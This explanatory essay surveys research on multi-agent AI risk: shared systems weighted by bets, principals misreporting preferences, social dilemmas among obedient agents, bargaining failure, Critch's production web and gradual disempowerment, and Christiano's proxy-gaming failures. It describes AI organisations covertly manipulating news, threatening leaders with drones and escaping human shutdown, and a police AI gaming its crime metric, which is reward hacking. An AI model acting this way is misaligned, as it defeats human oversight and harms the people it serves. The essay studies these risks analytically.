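Suppose two countries with equal weights share a system that manages a river. The first gives a drought a probability of 0.8 and the second gives it 0.2. If the drought comes, the weights become proportional to 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, a ratio of 4 to 1. The system then counts the first country's interests four times as heavily as the second's, including interests that have nothing to do with rain. If there is no drought, the ratio is 1 to 4.

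Both countries like this arrangement beforehand because, by its own beliefs, each expects its weight to average 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. They can't both be right, but each would reject a policy that kept the weights at 0.5.

The formula looks like Bayes' rule, and Critch's proof uses this resemblance. He imagined a hidden coin that picks either Alice or Bob. The world works as the chosen person believes, and that person's utility is the one to pursue. A system that does as well as possible in this imaginary world, updating its beliefs about the coin as it goes, is Pareto optimal for the real Alice and Bob. A principal who predicts well gains weight only because they have won what amounts to a bet, not because their values are better.

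The theorem assumes that the principals know each other's beliefs and still disagree. But if the second country had rainfall records that the first had never seen, the first should change its forecast instead of betting. Critch suggested that a principal might trade some of its weight for such information, and left the method for future work.

### What happens to the loser

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018), Desai, Critch and Russell built a small system that works this way. It moved around a simulated frozen lake with two goals. Principal 1 wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed that every move would succeed. Principal 2 wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that each move had a 20% chance of slipping to a neighbouring square.

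In the first run, moves always succeeded. The system set off towards goal 2, but after eight moves it turned and went to goal 1. Principal 1 had given those eight successes a probability of 1 and Principal 2 a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, so the ratio of their weights had shifted about sixfold in Principal 1's favour. In the second run, the lake was slippery and the first move failed. Principal 1 had considered failure impossible, so that principal's weight fell permanently to 0.

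The researchers then ran 100 simulations at each step to estimate how much reward the losing principal, Principal 2, still expected. The estimate fell sharply only after the system turned round. Desai and colleagues acknowledged that a real principal might try to end the arrangement at that point. The experiment is tiny, but it shows the main practical difficulty, which is that somebody has to hold the loser to a policy that was attractive only before the observations came in. A government might also find it hard to explain to its citizens that their interests now count for less because its forecasters were wrong.

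Critch wanted shared systems to be attractive because if two nations can't agree on a policy for one powerful AI system, each may build its own, which could start an unsafe development race. Critch and Russell hoped that better ways of sharing would make joint ownership more appealing, and also gave everyday examples, such as an office assistant that a whole team controls. The mathematics removes the need for nations to settle their factual disagreements before they share a system, but it doesn't address the fear that a partner will cheat.

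### Why principals may misreport what they want

A shared system also has to find out what its principals want, and Critch noted in 2017 that they may have reason to mislead it. A principal might exaggerate how well it could do alone, to get a higher weight, or exaggerate how much the system's decisions affect it.

Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) and Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) took up the problem in two papers that share the main title *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*. In an ordinary assistance game, a robot helps one person whose preferences it doesn't know and must learn by watching what the person does. The person has good reason to reveal those preferences accurately, because both want the same thing. With several people, the robot tries to maximise the sum of their utilities, while each person tries to maximise only their own.

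A robot that averages what it learns is easy to manipulate. Suppose it sets an office's temperature to the average of what two people ask for. Alice wants 18 degrees and Bob wants 22, so honest requests would produce 20. If Bob asks for 26 instead, the average is 22, exactly what he wants. In general, with *N* people, each does best to ask for

*N* × (own target) − (sum of the others' requests)

Alice can use the same formula and respond to Bob's 26 by asking for 10. The robot then learns very little about what either of them likes. Fickinger and colleagues showed that people can similarly manipulate a widely used family of learning methods, and that a computer can quickly find a nearly ideal misleading demonstration.

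*Complexity of Mechanism Design* states the usual form of a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard: under any method for choosing among three or more outcomes, someone will sometimes do better by misreporting their preferences, unless one person dictates the choice. Randomising helps only a little, because the only random procedures that leave nobody a reason to misreport are lotteries over rules that allow only two possible outcomes and rules that let a single person choose.

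The theorem assumes that people could have any preferences. With three workers, the office could avoid the problem by setting the thermostat to the middle request, because each worker has one favourite temperature and likes others less the further they are from it. But people's preferences about complicated tasks are seldom this simple. Economists also use payments to give people a reason to be honest, which would require the AI system to move money between its principals.

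Principals don't always gain by misreporting their preferences. Fickinger and colleagues simulated two people teaching a robot on a 5-by-6 grid with three features. The second person valued the first feature at 0.9, the second at 1 and the third at 0. This person did best with an honest demonstration when the first person cared only about the first feature, but did better by misleading the robot when the first person cared only about the third, which the second person didn't value. The incentive to mislead seems to grow as the principals' preferences conflict more.

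Both papers propose a partial remedy, which is to learn from actions that matter to the people who take them. The researchers call such a method *collegial*. If Bob has to sit in a room at 26 degrees while he teaches the robot, lying has a downside for him. In a vote among three options with three voters, a third of possible preferences give a voter some reason to vote strategically if votes count only through the result. That falls to a ninth if voters also receive the direct value of the option they vote for. If the direct consequences matter enough, everyone is honest under any rule, but in the grid experiment they had to matter about 100 times as much as the robot's later behaviour.

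Fickinger and colleagues apply the idea to Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Tay learned from the people who talked to it, and within 24 hours pranksters had taught it to make racist remarks. If it had learned from people's work accounts, the pranksters would have had something to lose.

The remedy seems weakest when the stakes are highest, because it requires people to care at least as much about the demonstration as about what the AI system does later. If the system ran a country's economy, they would care more about what it did later. A government might well keep up an expensive pretence for a year to gain decades of influence over such a system.

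Honest demonstrations can also omit information needed to find a fair compromise. Suppose Alice values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and Bob values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The second option has the highest total value, 0.8 compared with 0.6 for each of the others, but neither Alice nor Bob would ever choose it. A robot that observes only their first choices therefore cannot learn that the second option has the highest total.

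### When each principal has a system

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes "vertical" from "horizontal" coordination. Vertical coordination is between an AI system and the person it works for, and the person's wishes come first. Horizontal coordination is between parties whose wishes all count. Alignment research mostly concerns the vertical kind. The paper's agenda takes the preferences of people and machines as given and looks for ways they could all do better.

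Opportunities to cooperate are very common. If two players each have two options, and each ranks the four possible results, there are 144 different games, and in the vast majority the players have at least some interest in common. Games of pure conflict, in which whatever helps one player hurts the other, are unusual. Yet many of the best-known achievements in AI research have been in such games, including chess, go and two-player poker. In a rough check of citations, the researchers found that about 10 to 15% of the multi-agent work cited in machine-learning papers concerned pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics.

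Machines that work well with each other may also have trouble with people. For example, self-driving cars that handled other self-driving cars well struggled with human drivers who crept forward at junctions.

Dafoe and colleagues group the abilities that cooperation requires under understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. A self-driving car needs to understand that a pedestrian looking at a phone may not have noticed the car, and to communicate that it has seen debris on the road. It may let another car into its lane only if the other driver can commit to moving on. A city's drivers might benefit from an institution such as a well-designed congestion charge. They also give pandemic preparation as an example with far higher stakes. Countries gain from agreements to share data and supplies but face strong pressure to break them in a crisis.

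### Ten firms and a safety check

A *social dilemma* extends the prisoner's dilemma to any number of parties. Suppose ten firms each have an AI system that decides whether to run a safety check before releasing a product. A firm that skips the check gains 3, but each of the ten firms, including that one, loses 1, perhaps from accidents that damage the whole industry.

| Firms that skip the check | Result for a firm that skips | Result for a firm that checks |
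|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 6 | −3 | −6 |
| 9 | −6 | −9 |
| 10 | −7 | – |

Skipping always improves a firm's own result by 3 − 1 = 2. For example, if nine firms skip, the tenth gets −9 by checking and −7 by skipping too. Each owner therefore wants to skip, each AI system obeys, and all ten firms end up with −7 when they could have had 0. Every system is intent-aligned, and none has deceived anyone. Better intent alignment would not help, and more capable systems might find the profitable shortcut sooner. A single owner of all ten firms would never skip, because each skipped check loses the group 10 and gains it only 3.

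The numbers are invented, so they show only that obedient systems can produce a bad result, not that they often will. A firm would have enough self-interest to run the check if its accidents mainly harmed itself, or if customers or courts could tell which firm was to blame. The dilemma arises only when harm spreads widely and is hard to trace, which is the kind of harm Critch expected companies to neglect.

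### Promises that nobody can rely on

The ten firms understand their situation perfectly, so more information would not help them. Talking would not help either, because each firm wants the others to run the check but would skip its own no matter what the firms promised. They have a *commitment problem*, meaning they can't make promises or threats that others have reason to believe.

A conditional commitment would solve this problem. Suppose each firm could bind itself to run the check if and only if the other nine do. Once nine firms have done this, the tenth gets 0 if it checks and −7 if it skips, because skipping releases the others from their promise. An unconditional promise by one firm would achieve much less, because the others would still gain 2 by skipping. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of several American states that have promised to award their electoral votes to the winner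 of the national popular vote, but only once enough other states have made the same promise.

A smaller group could also make a useful agreement. If four firms bind themselves to check while the other six skip, each of the four gets −6, which is better than the −7 it would get if everyone skipped. But the six outsiders each get −3, so every firm would rather be an outsider and may wait for others to join.

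The law can instead change the payoffs by imposing a fine. If the fine is above 2 and certain to be imposed, skipping is unprofitable. Repetition can have a similar effect without a government. Suppose the firms face the same choice every year, and once any firm skips, all of them skip in every later year. A firm that skips first gains 2 that year and loses 7 in each later year. Skipping is then profitable only if the firm values each year at less than two ninths of the year before.

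Both remedies require somebody to find out who skipped. Repetition also works only if the industry continues into another year, so it gives little protection against a first accident so severe that the industry or its customers don't recover.

AI could make commitments easier. Tamper-proof recordings from a car's sensors could show who caused a crash, and automated contracts can carry out an agreement without a court. Firms might also hand the decision to a third party they all trust. Dafoe and colleagues wanted researchers to develop such tools, along with reputation systems and languages for writing conditional contracts.

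### Bargaining failure

The firms all prefer the same agreement, in which everyone checks. Often, though, there are many possible agreements and the parties disagree about which to choose. *Bargaining failure* occurs when they reach none of them, even though some agreement would leave everybody better off. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton 2020), a research agenda published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, treats bargaining failure as a central concern. Clifton drew on fields from game theory to international relations to look for technical and political ways to prevent conflict between AI systems powerful enough to transform society.

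A simple model of war shows how bargaining can fail. Two countries, each advised by an AI system, dispute territory worth 10. If they fight, the winner takes all of it and each side suffers losses worth 1. If both believe that the first country has a 60% chance of winning, fighting is worth 6 − 1 = 5 to the first and 4 − 1 = 3 to the second. Any division that gives the first country between 5 and 7 is better for both than war.

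Now suppose the first country's system estimates that country's chance of winning at 70%, while the second country's system estimates its own country's chance at 60%. War then seems worth 6 to the first country and 5 to the second. Satisfying both would take 11, but there are only 10 to divide. This shortfall can arise even if each system accurately reports its estimate to its owner.

Such disagreement helped Alice and Bob, because their shared robot could turn it into a bet. The two countries could also bet on the quality of their armies, but they have no shared system to enforce the bet. They also can't settle the matter by reporting their strength, since each gains by exaggerating it. Even without deception, communication may be too slow. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, diplomatic messages could take more than 12 hours to process, and Washington and Moscow installed a hotline afterwards.

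In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the same model to a conflict between people and AI systems of broadly human ability. Goldstein expects estimates of strength to differ especially widely there, because people have trouble measuring what AI systems can do and interpreting them, and because the two sides would analyse information differently.

Bargaining can fail even when both sides have the same information. Suppose one country's AI programme will make it much stronger in five years. That country offers its rival half of a disputed territory, but nothing will stop it from taking the rest once it is strong enough. The rival may prefer to fight now, while it still has a chance. Dafoe and colleagues note that peace between great powers may depend on avoiding abrupt changes in relative power. Rapid AI progress could produce such changes. If both countries advanced equally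 fast, however, neither would have this reason to attack.

Stronger commitments would help in this case but could cause trouble in others. If each country irrevocably instructed its AI system to accept no less than 6 of the 10, they could never agree. The ability to make believable promises also makes threats believable. Dafoe and colleagues devote a section to such downsides, including coercion, exclusion and collusion. The pricing agents that kept prices high, for example, cooperated successfully at their customers' expense.

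Stefan Torges (2021) of the Center on Long-Term Risk argued that bargaining failure between AI systems could be an existential risk, and that aligning each system would not sufficiently address it. Other researchers expect aligned systems to bargain well on people's behalf. Torges's article, *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, suggests helping developers reach agreements, perhaps especially to build one joint system. A joint system would remove the conflict between systems but bring back the problems of sharing one, since the developers would have to agree on how to weight their preferences and would each have reasons to misreport them.

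### A taxonomy of multi-agent risks

By 2025 researchers had enough cases to attempt a general classification. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) describes three ways in which groups of AI systems can fail. In *miscoordination*, systems with compatible goals get in one another's way, as in the paper's case study of driving systems that fail to coordinate with partners they have not met before. In *conflict*, as with the ten firms, their goals differ and they end up with a worse result than one they could have agreed on. In *collusion*, as with the pricing agents, they cooperate when people would rather they didn't.

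The taxonomy also lists seven risk factors, any of which can contribute to more than one type of failure. Most of the examples in this table come from cases already described.

| Risk factor | Illustration |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Two countries overestimate their chances in a war |
| Network effects | False claims spread from one AI system to the next |
| Selection pressures | Owners who loosen their systems' limits outcompete those who don't |
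| Destabilising dynamics | Trading programs contribute to a sudden market crash |
| Commitment and trust | Ten firms can't rely on one another's promises |
| Emergent agency | A pool of services begins to pursue a goal that no part of it has |
| Multi-agent security | AI agents attack another agent that oversees them |

The evidence for these factors is uneven. Markets have crashed, but nobody has shown that a large pool of services has acquired a dangerous goal of its own. The list is more useful for deciding what to check than for estimating what is likely to happen.

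The three types of failure call for different remedies. *Institutional AI: A Governance Framework for Distributional AGI Safety* (2026) points out that when systems miscoordinate, they fail to achieve their own objectives. Engineers can reduce miscoordination with common protocols and better error handling, and every owner has a reason to pay for the work. Conflict and collusion arise from actions that serve an individual system's objective. The paper also claims that under certain conditions agents will inevitably drift towards such actions regardless of their safety training. This seems too strong, because training can change what a system is willing to do, just as changing the pricing agents' instructions changed the prices they charged.

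These failures are also hard to find by testing one system at a time. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) states that evaluations of single agents can't predict dangers such as collusion and cascading errors, which arise only when agents interact. Each of the ten firms' systems would pass a test of whether it follows its owner's instructions. An evaluator would have to run all ten together, with their owners' real incentives, to discover the loss of 7, and no single firm has much reason to pay for that test.

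## Critch's production web and processes that no single agent drives

The ten firms that skipped their safety checks lost only money, but in March 2021 Critch described how a whole economy with the same kind of problem might destroy the conditions people need to live. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* gives several stories in which humanity dies out because of AI, though no single person, company or machine is the cause. His earlier writing had urged researchers to study interactions among many AI systems, but it contained no concrete story of how such interactions could kill everyone.

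### The production web

In the first story, researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing technology companies use it to build "management assistants", which study a company's cash flow, workflows and messages, then recommend more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can direct their staff and even settle personal conflicts. Companies that keep human managers fall behind, so automation spreads through nearly every industry, and some companies automate even the chief executive's job.

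The most automated companies negotiate fastest and begin to trade among themselves. Some supply materials, land, buildings and power, and a new kind of manufacturer uses these and robots to build almost anything. Critch calls this group the *production web*, and it can keep operating without any input from other companies. One of its members develops software that does engineering work, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, machines have replaced the human workers at most of these companies, who leave with very generous retirement packages.

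So far most people are better off, since the companies sell them plenty of goods very cheaply. Each company roughly aims to maximise production in its industry, but its real objective is a large, opaque set of parameters that developers tuned when the software was new. Waiting for banks wastes time, so the companies switch to digital currencies, and auditors lose the paper trail. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. The courts can't help much, because competition law depends on showing harm to consumers, and consumers are benefiting from the low prices.

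By the time people agree that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, the companies' facilities are well defended, and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies no longer have to please anyone, and less and less of what they do benefits people. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without, gradually run out.

The early steps are easy to believe because each one makes somebody money. The last steps are much harder to follow, because Critch doesn't describe a particular decision by which a company stops serving its customers and owners. Christiano and another alignment researcher, Vanessa Kosoy, challenged him on this.

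### The same ending by other routes

Critch then rewrote the story, changing who does what and when.

| Version | What AI automates first | How people lose track of the companies |
|---|---|---|
| Management first | Management, then engineering | Companies abandon banks for digital currencies |
| Engineering first | Engineering, then management | As in the management-first version |
| Banks adapt | Management | Banks automate, and countries loosen their rules |
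| Flash economy | Bargaining between companies | Automated organisations win people over with gifts and selected news |

In the engineering-first version, the original product is a coding assistant. Companies use it to write negotiating software because they still have to make deals with customers and one another. Management software comes later.

The version in which banks adapt is the most useful for understanding politics, because people in it try to stop what is happening. Some banks automate themselves to keep up with the flow of payments, so there is still a paper trail. Regulators demand detailed reports on what the companies spend and how their objectives will benefit society. But some countries adopt looser rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then relax their rules or lose importance. When citizens ask for a shutdown, governments find that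 it would mean a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. The countries are in much the same position as the ten firms. Critch doesn't consider whether a few large economies might agree on strict rules and refuse to trade with anyone who broke them.

### A flash economy and a flash war

The fourth version takes a year or two. A fictional company, CoinMart, launches a digital currency called GasCoin and gives away bargaining software to encourage people to use it. Developers use the software to build decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), programs that make deals and hold money on their own. These DAOs look for businesses that would profit from working together, introduce them by email and take a share of the proceeds. There are five DAOs by day 30 and dozens by day 60.

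Most of the DAOs soon buy computing power to improve their bargaining. By day 90, many can predict how human institutions, including the stock market, will behave. One sets up anonymous news sites and leaks true information about companies, timed to make those companies more willing to deal with DAOs. By day 150, almost every major company does business with DAOs. Construction of mines and factories starts within six months.

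One rich DAO then hires about 100,000 carpenters, almost a tenth of the world's total, to build free houses with the help of robots. They finish 10,000 houses a day at first, and 100,000 a day by the end of the first year, with the help of more robots. Homeowners might object to falling house prices, so many of them receive free cars and yachts. Early in the second year, a DAO brokers a deal to abolish nuclear weapons, after armed drones have visited some of the leaders. Three DAOs then start to cover the Earth with factories that build more factories. When one expands faster than the others, they agree to divide the planet into three sectors to avoid fighting.

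Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more a day until its resources run out. If none ran out, the number of factories would multiply by six every day, and one factory would become 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, in ten days. The actual growth rate would therefore depend on how fast the machines could find and move materials, and better bargaining would help with that only to a limited extent.

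The culprits are also more obvious in this version than in the slower ones. A program that secretly runs news sites to change other people's decisions, or sends drones to threaten heads of state, acts much like the AI in a sudden takeover. Critch accepted that a single agent could build such factories, but he thought they were more likely to appear when several agents compete, because competition favours whoever produces fastest.

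His other fast story is a *flash war*. Two rival countries each develop an AI system to monitor the other's weapons, hoping to deter an attack. In one version, each system is set to retaliate automatically with everything its country has, and one malfunctions, starting a war that kills everybody. In the other version, people watch the systems' reports under public instructions to retaliate in the same way, and a false report from one system leads to a war that also kills everybody.

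Better detection systems would make either accident less likely. But Critch pointed out that a false alarm can kill everyone only if the countries have already agreed to answer threats with threats. He thought a slow war would leave more time for peacemaking, though it could also end in extinction if each side reluctantly kept building deadlier robots.

Critch suggested that some AI researchers should study the fast stories first. Machines make most of the decisions in these stories, so a researcher can specify each step exactly and then see what changes when people carry out some steps more slowly.

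### Robust agent-agnostic processes

Critch calls what the versions have in common a *robust agent-agnostic process* (RAAP), a process in a many-agent system whose outcome depends little on which agents carry out which steps.

Critch's everyday example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one of them, the rest keep walking and the straggler catches up. It is also agent-agnostic because the group still arrives if different people lead at different times. Somebody who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere. Critch believed that some dangers from AI are similar, in that aligning or shutting down one system or company might not be enough, and might even be harder than changing the larger arrangement it belongs to.

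One way to test whether a process fits the definition is to swap the agents or reorder the steps and see whether the outcome stays the same. Critch's stories pass this test, but because he chose their outcomes, they show only that he finds the result plausible by several routes, not that it would happen by any of them.

The experiments on automated pricing come closer to a real test. Simple learning programs and GPT-4 are very different systems, yet both kept prices high, which suggests that the structure of the market explains much of the result. The agents also mattered, since GPT-4's prices varied with its instructions.

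The flash war does worse on this test. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that American missiles were on their way, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm. The people in Critch's second version follow their instructions, but Petrov used his own judgement, and a different officer might not have. The outcome of a single alarm can therefore depend on one person. Deterrence could still be a robust danger over many years and many alarms, because the right person would have to be on duty every time.

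### What keeps a process on course

Critch reasoned that a robust process probably has a *control loop* that sustains it, much as a thermostat keeps a room at one temperature. In the production web, the loop is competition. Companies that produce faster grow, and slower ones shrink or copy them. This happens whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first, and whether banks automate or companies stop using them. Someone who has identified the loop can therefore predict that machines will replace people, even without knowing the order.

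Critch compared two explanations of how humanity might die in the production web. One is that many agents each contributed, with none mainly responsible, which suggests giving every agent a strong preference against the marginalisation of people. The other is that competition to produce gradually excluded people from control and then from existence, which suggests reducing competitive pressure and finding more cooperative ways for companies to interact. He thought the two explanations were as compatible as chemistry and biology, and that people would arguably need both remedies. He admitted that nobody had worked out how much competition would be tolerable.

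Some such processes can be beneficial. Critch endorsed Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield's proposal for a market in AI regulation, in which competition to find good rules would help regulation keep pace with technology.

Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who comments on LessWrong as tkgilbert and helped Critch with the concept, explained "agent-agnostic" in terms of roles. Some outcomes are easier to understand through the relationship between producers and consumers than through what any one firm does. An investigator would then ask whether the market has monopolies or unions, where regulation applies, and whether companies are likely to capture the regulator. Gilbert thought the most likely path to a many-agent catastrophe was a market failure that might require new grounds for enforcing competition law against AI firms.

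Gilbert's version is easier to investigate, since economists know how to look for monopolies. But the remedy, competition law, usually tries to make companies compete harder, and in Critch's stories competition drives people out. If the boards of all the companies agreed to automate more slowly, they might be breaking that law.

### How strong is the pressure?

The main weakness of the idea is that it is easy to name a process without showing what sustains it or when it would stop. "Competitive pressure to produce" is present in every market, and most markets have not excluded people. Suppose automated companies begin with 1% of an economy and grow at a rate *a* each year, while companies run by people grow at a rate *h*. The automated companies will have half the economy after

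*t* = ln 99 / ln((1 + *a*)/(1 + *h*))

years. If *a* is 10% and *h* is 5%, this takes about 99 years. If *a* is 50%, it takes about 13. The control loop is the same in both cases, but in the first there would be several generations in which to notice the problem and do something about it. In both cases the companies run by people keep growing the whole time. They go out of business only if the automated companies take their customers or the things they need to buy, so a complete account would have to include those too.

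The stories also assume that companies nearly always adopt the most efficient method available. Real companies can stay inefficient for decades if they have a monopoly, a loyal public or a friendly government.

Some of the earlier work that Critch cited as "successes" in this way of thinking has the same limitation, and some of it helps address it. The standard example is a race to the bottom on safety among AI companies, but Critch also mentioned later policy research which found that industries have raced to the top or to the middle. Competitive industries can have different outcomes, so an analyst has to find out what the competitors are rewarded for.

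The blogger Scott Alexander had already described an "ascended economy", a self-contained network of companies that operates without people and comes to disregard their values. Critch added that it hardly matters who carries out each step. Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe had written about "structural risk", which comes from the relationship between parties, such as the distrust between the countries in the flash war. Katja Grace of AI Impacts had imagined a businessman, Bob, who uses AI to build a thriving company and in exchange lets the AI have the future. The disaster requires both Bob's misuse of the system and the system's bad values.

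Critch complained that almost none of the researchers who did technical work on extinction also did technical work on groups of AI agents. He wanted more of these researchers to work together, and asked readers not to dismiss the problem just because he had not yet offered a solution.

### The 2023 version

In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) include the production web in a general classification of the ways AI could harm whole societies. Their categories depend on who is accountable and what those people expected.

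| Type of risk | Who caused the harm, and what they expected |
|---|---|
| Diffusion of responsibility | Many creators, none mainly accountable |
| Bigger than expected | One group that expected no major effect |
| Worse than expected | One group that expected a major effect but no substantial danger |
| Wilful indifference | One group that foresaw the harm and accepted it as a side effect |
| Criminal weaponisation | Creators outside government who intended harm |
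| State weaponisation | A state that intended harm |

ARCHES began with the same question, whether any one group was responsible. The new scheme also covers disasters smaller than extinction and has two separate categories for deliberate harm. Critch and Russell acknowledge that a classification can cover every case without being useful, as it would if it sorted disasters by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month.

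They illustrate diffusion of responsibility with a smaller story before the production web. Employers use a free algorithm to predict whether an applicant is likely to be arrested within a year. Innocent people who resemble past offenders can't find work, and some of them steal to live. Police use the same algorithm to decide whom to investigate, so they arrest more unemployed people, and these arrests appear to confirm the predictions. The control loop is easier to see here than in the production web because each step creates the evidence for the next.

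The companies in the production web now pursue some mixture of profit, size, market share and social status, rather than simply maximising production. Their software learned these goals by imitating human business leaders. The ending is also more open, because people have to decide when and how to shut the companies down by force. At best this brings decades of economic dislocation and perhaps famine, and at worst there is a war with the automated companies, or everyone dies before organising a defence.

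The most useful addition is the idea that a fast company gains from choosing fast partners as well as from automating its own work. Suppose an automated company can approve a contract in one minute and a company run by people needs a day. An automated buyer making deals in sequence could complete 1,440 with the automated supplier in the time it takes to complete one with the slower company. This would explain why automated companies come to trade mainly with each other, which the 2021 stories described but did not explain. Economists could also measure whether the share of automated companies' trade that stays among themselves rises as they get faster, as this account predicts.

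Critch and Russell compare the resulting dependence to that of some ants that feed on acacia trees, lose the ability to digest other food, and end up protecting the trees. They also mention the oil industry, which people built and now find very hard to regulate. The oil comparison fits the present better than the end of the story, since oil companies still need human workers and customers.

Critch and Russell propose regulating algorithms as food and drugs are regulated, developing a new technical field to support that regulation, and setting up one or more institutions to oversee the worldwide "algorithmic economy". These institutions would check for self-contained production webs and assess whether people could still shut down or redirect that economy. A possible first step is to require companies to report their use of very large amounts of computing. Critch and Russell warn that if only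 some countries adopt such rules, they may change only where harmful algorithms run.

### Gradual disempowerment

The best-known successor to these stories is *Position* (2025), a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning by Kulveit, Douglas and four colleagues, including David Krueger, Critch's co-author on ARCHES. They warn of what they call *gradual disempowerment*, in which small improvements in AI weaken people's influence over the systems society depends on, without any sudden takeover.

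The argument begins with why economies, cultures and states serve people now. People have some direct control over them, such as through votes and decisions about what to buy. These systems also need people to function, which gives them an incentive to keep people alive, educated and reasonably content. AI can weaken both kinds of influence by doing the work that people do now.

Companies need workers, and wages give workers the power to decide what companies make. If AI systems do most of the work and make most of the business decisions, people earn a smaller share of income, and less of what the economy produces is for them.

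Until now, people have created, chosen and passed on nearly all stories and ideas. Practices that were very bad for the people who followed them tended to spread less. AI systems can produce far more material than people can, and some of it may spread by exploiting human weaknesses.

A state depends on its citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that taxes AI companies and uses AI for administration and policing depends on them less, so it has less reason to consult them. Citizens who object would also find it harder to force a change, because the security forces would no longer be made up of people who might refuse an order.

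Each change makes the others more likely. Companies with more money have more influence on politics and culture, and a public that trusts AI will resist further automation less. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be permanent and could lead to human extinction. They do not think anyone has a plausible plan to stop it, or that making individual AI systems do what their designers intend would be enough.

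This fills part of the gap in Critch's account. On this view, institutions now stay attached to human interests partly because they need people, and trouble will follow as that need declines. Countries with large oil revenues offer a rough comparison, because their governments can fund themselves without taxing citizens much. Many of them are autocracies, but Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil and remains one, so a government that needs its citizens' money less does not always stop listening to them.

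People may lose influence well before machines can work without them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, suggests that workers will compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with independent AI agents. If such teams do more work than people alone, employers will prefer them even if what they produce reflects human values less well. Important work could then drift away from what people value while people are still nominally doing it.

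### Critics and replies

The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours considers gradual disempowerment a potentially very important problem. Its profile, *Gradual disempowerment*, also reports disagreement about how serious the problem is and uncertainty about what anyone could do about it.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, one of the more sceptical responses, estimates that this kind of catastrophe is about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power in human hands or a disaster caused by misaligned AI. It also objects to the assumption that handing decisions to AI is bad, because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and aligned AI might handle hard problems better and leave people with more effective control over their situation. It also argues that if trouble comes gradually, people may be able to deal with it as it appears.

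Other critics have proposed economic safeguards that would give people an income without a job. People could own shares in the automated economy, or governments could tax it and distribute the money. Defenders of the argument reply that ordinary investors may find it hard to own a share of everything that matters. A tax also works only while the state is willing to collect it for its citizens' benefit, and the argument gives a reason to doubt that the state will stay willing.

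The dispute about alignment is harder to settle. Some critics expect that if AI systems are honest and wise, people can ask them whether humans are losing control and what to do about it. Defenders answer that companies and governments, more than individuals, will develop and direct these systems. A system that faithfully serves a ministry will preserve the ministry's aims, which may match the public's less well than they appear to. In one reply's example, an AI system warns its user that only a massive reform of government will help, then politely explains that it can't advise on anything that might destabilise the government. This is a fair objection to the idea that good advice is enough, but a weaker one to the critics' broader point, because honest warnings would still make it much harder for disempowerment to go unnoticed.

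Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the argument on sociological grounds. He complains that Kulveit and colleagues, like the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh in a similar scenario, include only feedback that makes matters worse. In their accounts, people watch the decline without organising against it. He argues that disruptive machines have repeatedly provoked resistance. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the early 1830s. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America went on strike for rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled, which may make them better at organising.

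Jedlička also expects AI to spread along different paths in different countries, and some of those paths may reverse. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger protection for workers than the United States, and China's government can control both the technology and what people hear about it. He thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could cause a major social upheaval, which he calls a *social singularity*, before the technology arrives.

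He is right that a prediction of steady decline needs to explain why people would put up with it. But resistance also has to succeed, and he concedes that the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived. In the version of the production web in which banks adapt, some countries have stricter rules than others, and the strict countries give way. The mechanism Kulveit and colleagues describe suggests why later resistance might also fail. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, so it would have little effect on a company that no longer needed its workers. On that reasoning, people have the best chance of changing course while companies and governments still depend on their work.

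## Christiano's failure stories and the dispute over where the fault lies

Christiano also described economies that slip out of human control, but he and Critch disagreed about the cause. Critch blamed competition between companies for the disaster in his production web scenario. Christiano thought such a disaster requires AI systems that fail their owners, and he had written two accounts of that kind of failure.

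### Getting what can be measured

The first half of *What failure looks like* starts with the example of a voter named Bob. An AI system used to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants is much harder, because no quick result shows whether the advice was good. Machine learning works by trying a huge number of strategies and keeping those that score well, so Christiano expected it to improve persuasion far more than advice.

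The same gap exists wherever people can measure only a stand-in for what they want. Suppose a city has 1,000 crimes a year and residents report 600 of them. A police AI system could prevent 100 crimes, which would bring reports down to 540. Or it could make reporting so tedious that residents report only 40% of crimes, which would bring reports down to 400 without preventing any crime. If developers train the system to reduce reported crime, it will learn to make reporting tedious.

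A related phenomenon, which economists call Goodhart's law, is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *against proxy*, a philosophy paper, connects the law to two concerns in machine learning, reward hacking and wireheading. In reward hacking, a system scores well on a simplified goal by doing something nobody wanted. In wireheading, it tampers with the score itself. Christiano thought failures like these would spread through whole institutions.

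| What people measure | What they want | What they eventually get |
|---|---|---|
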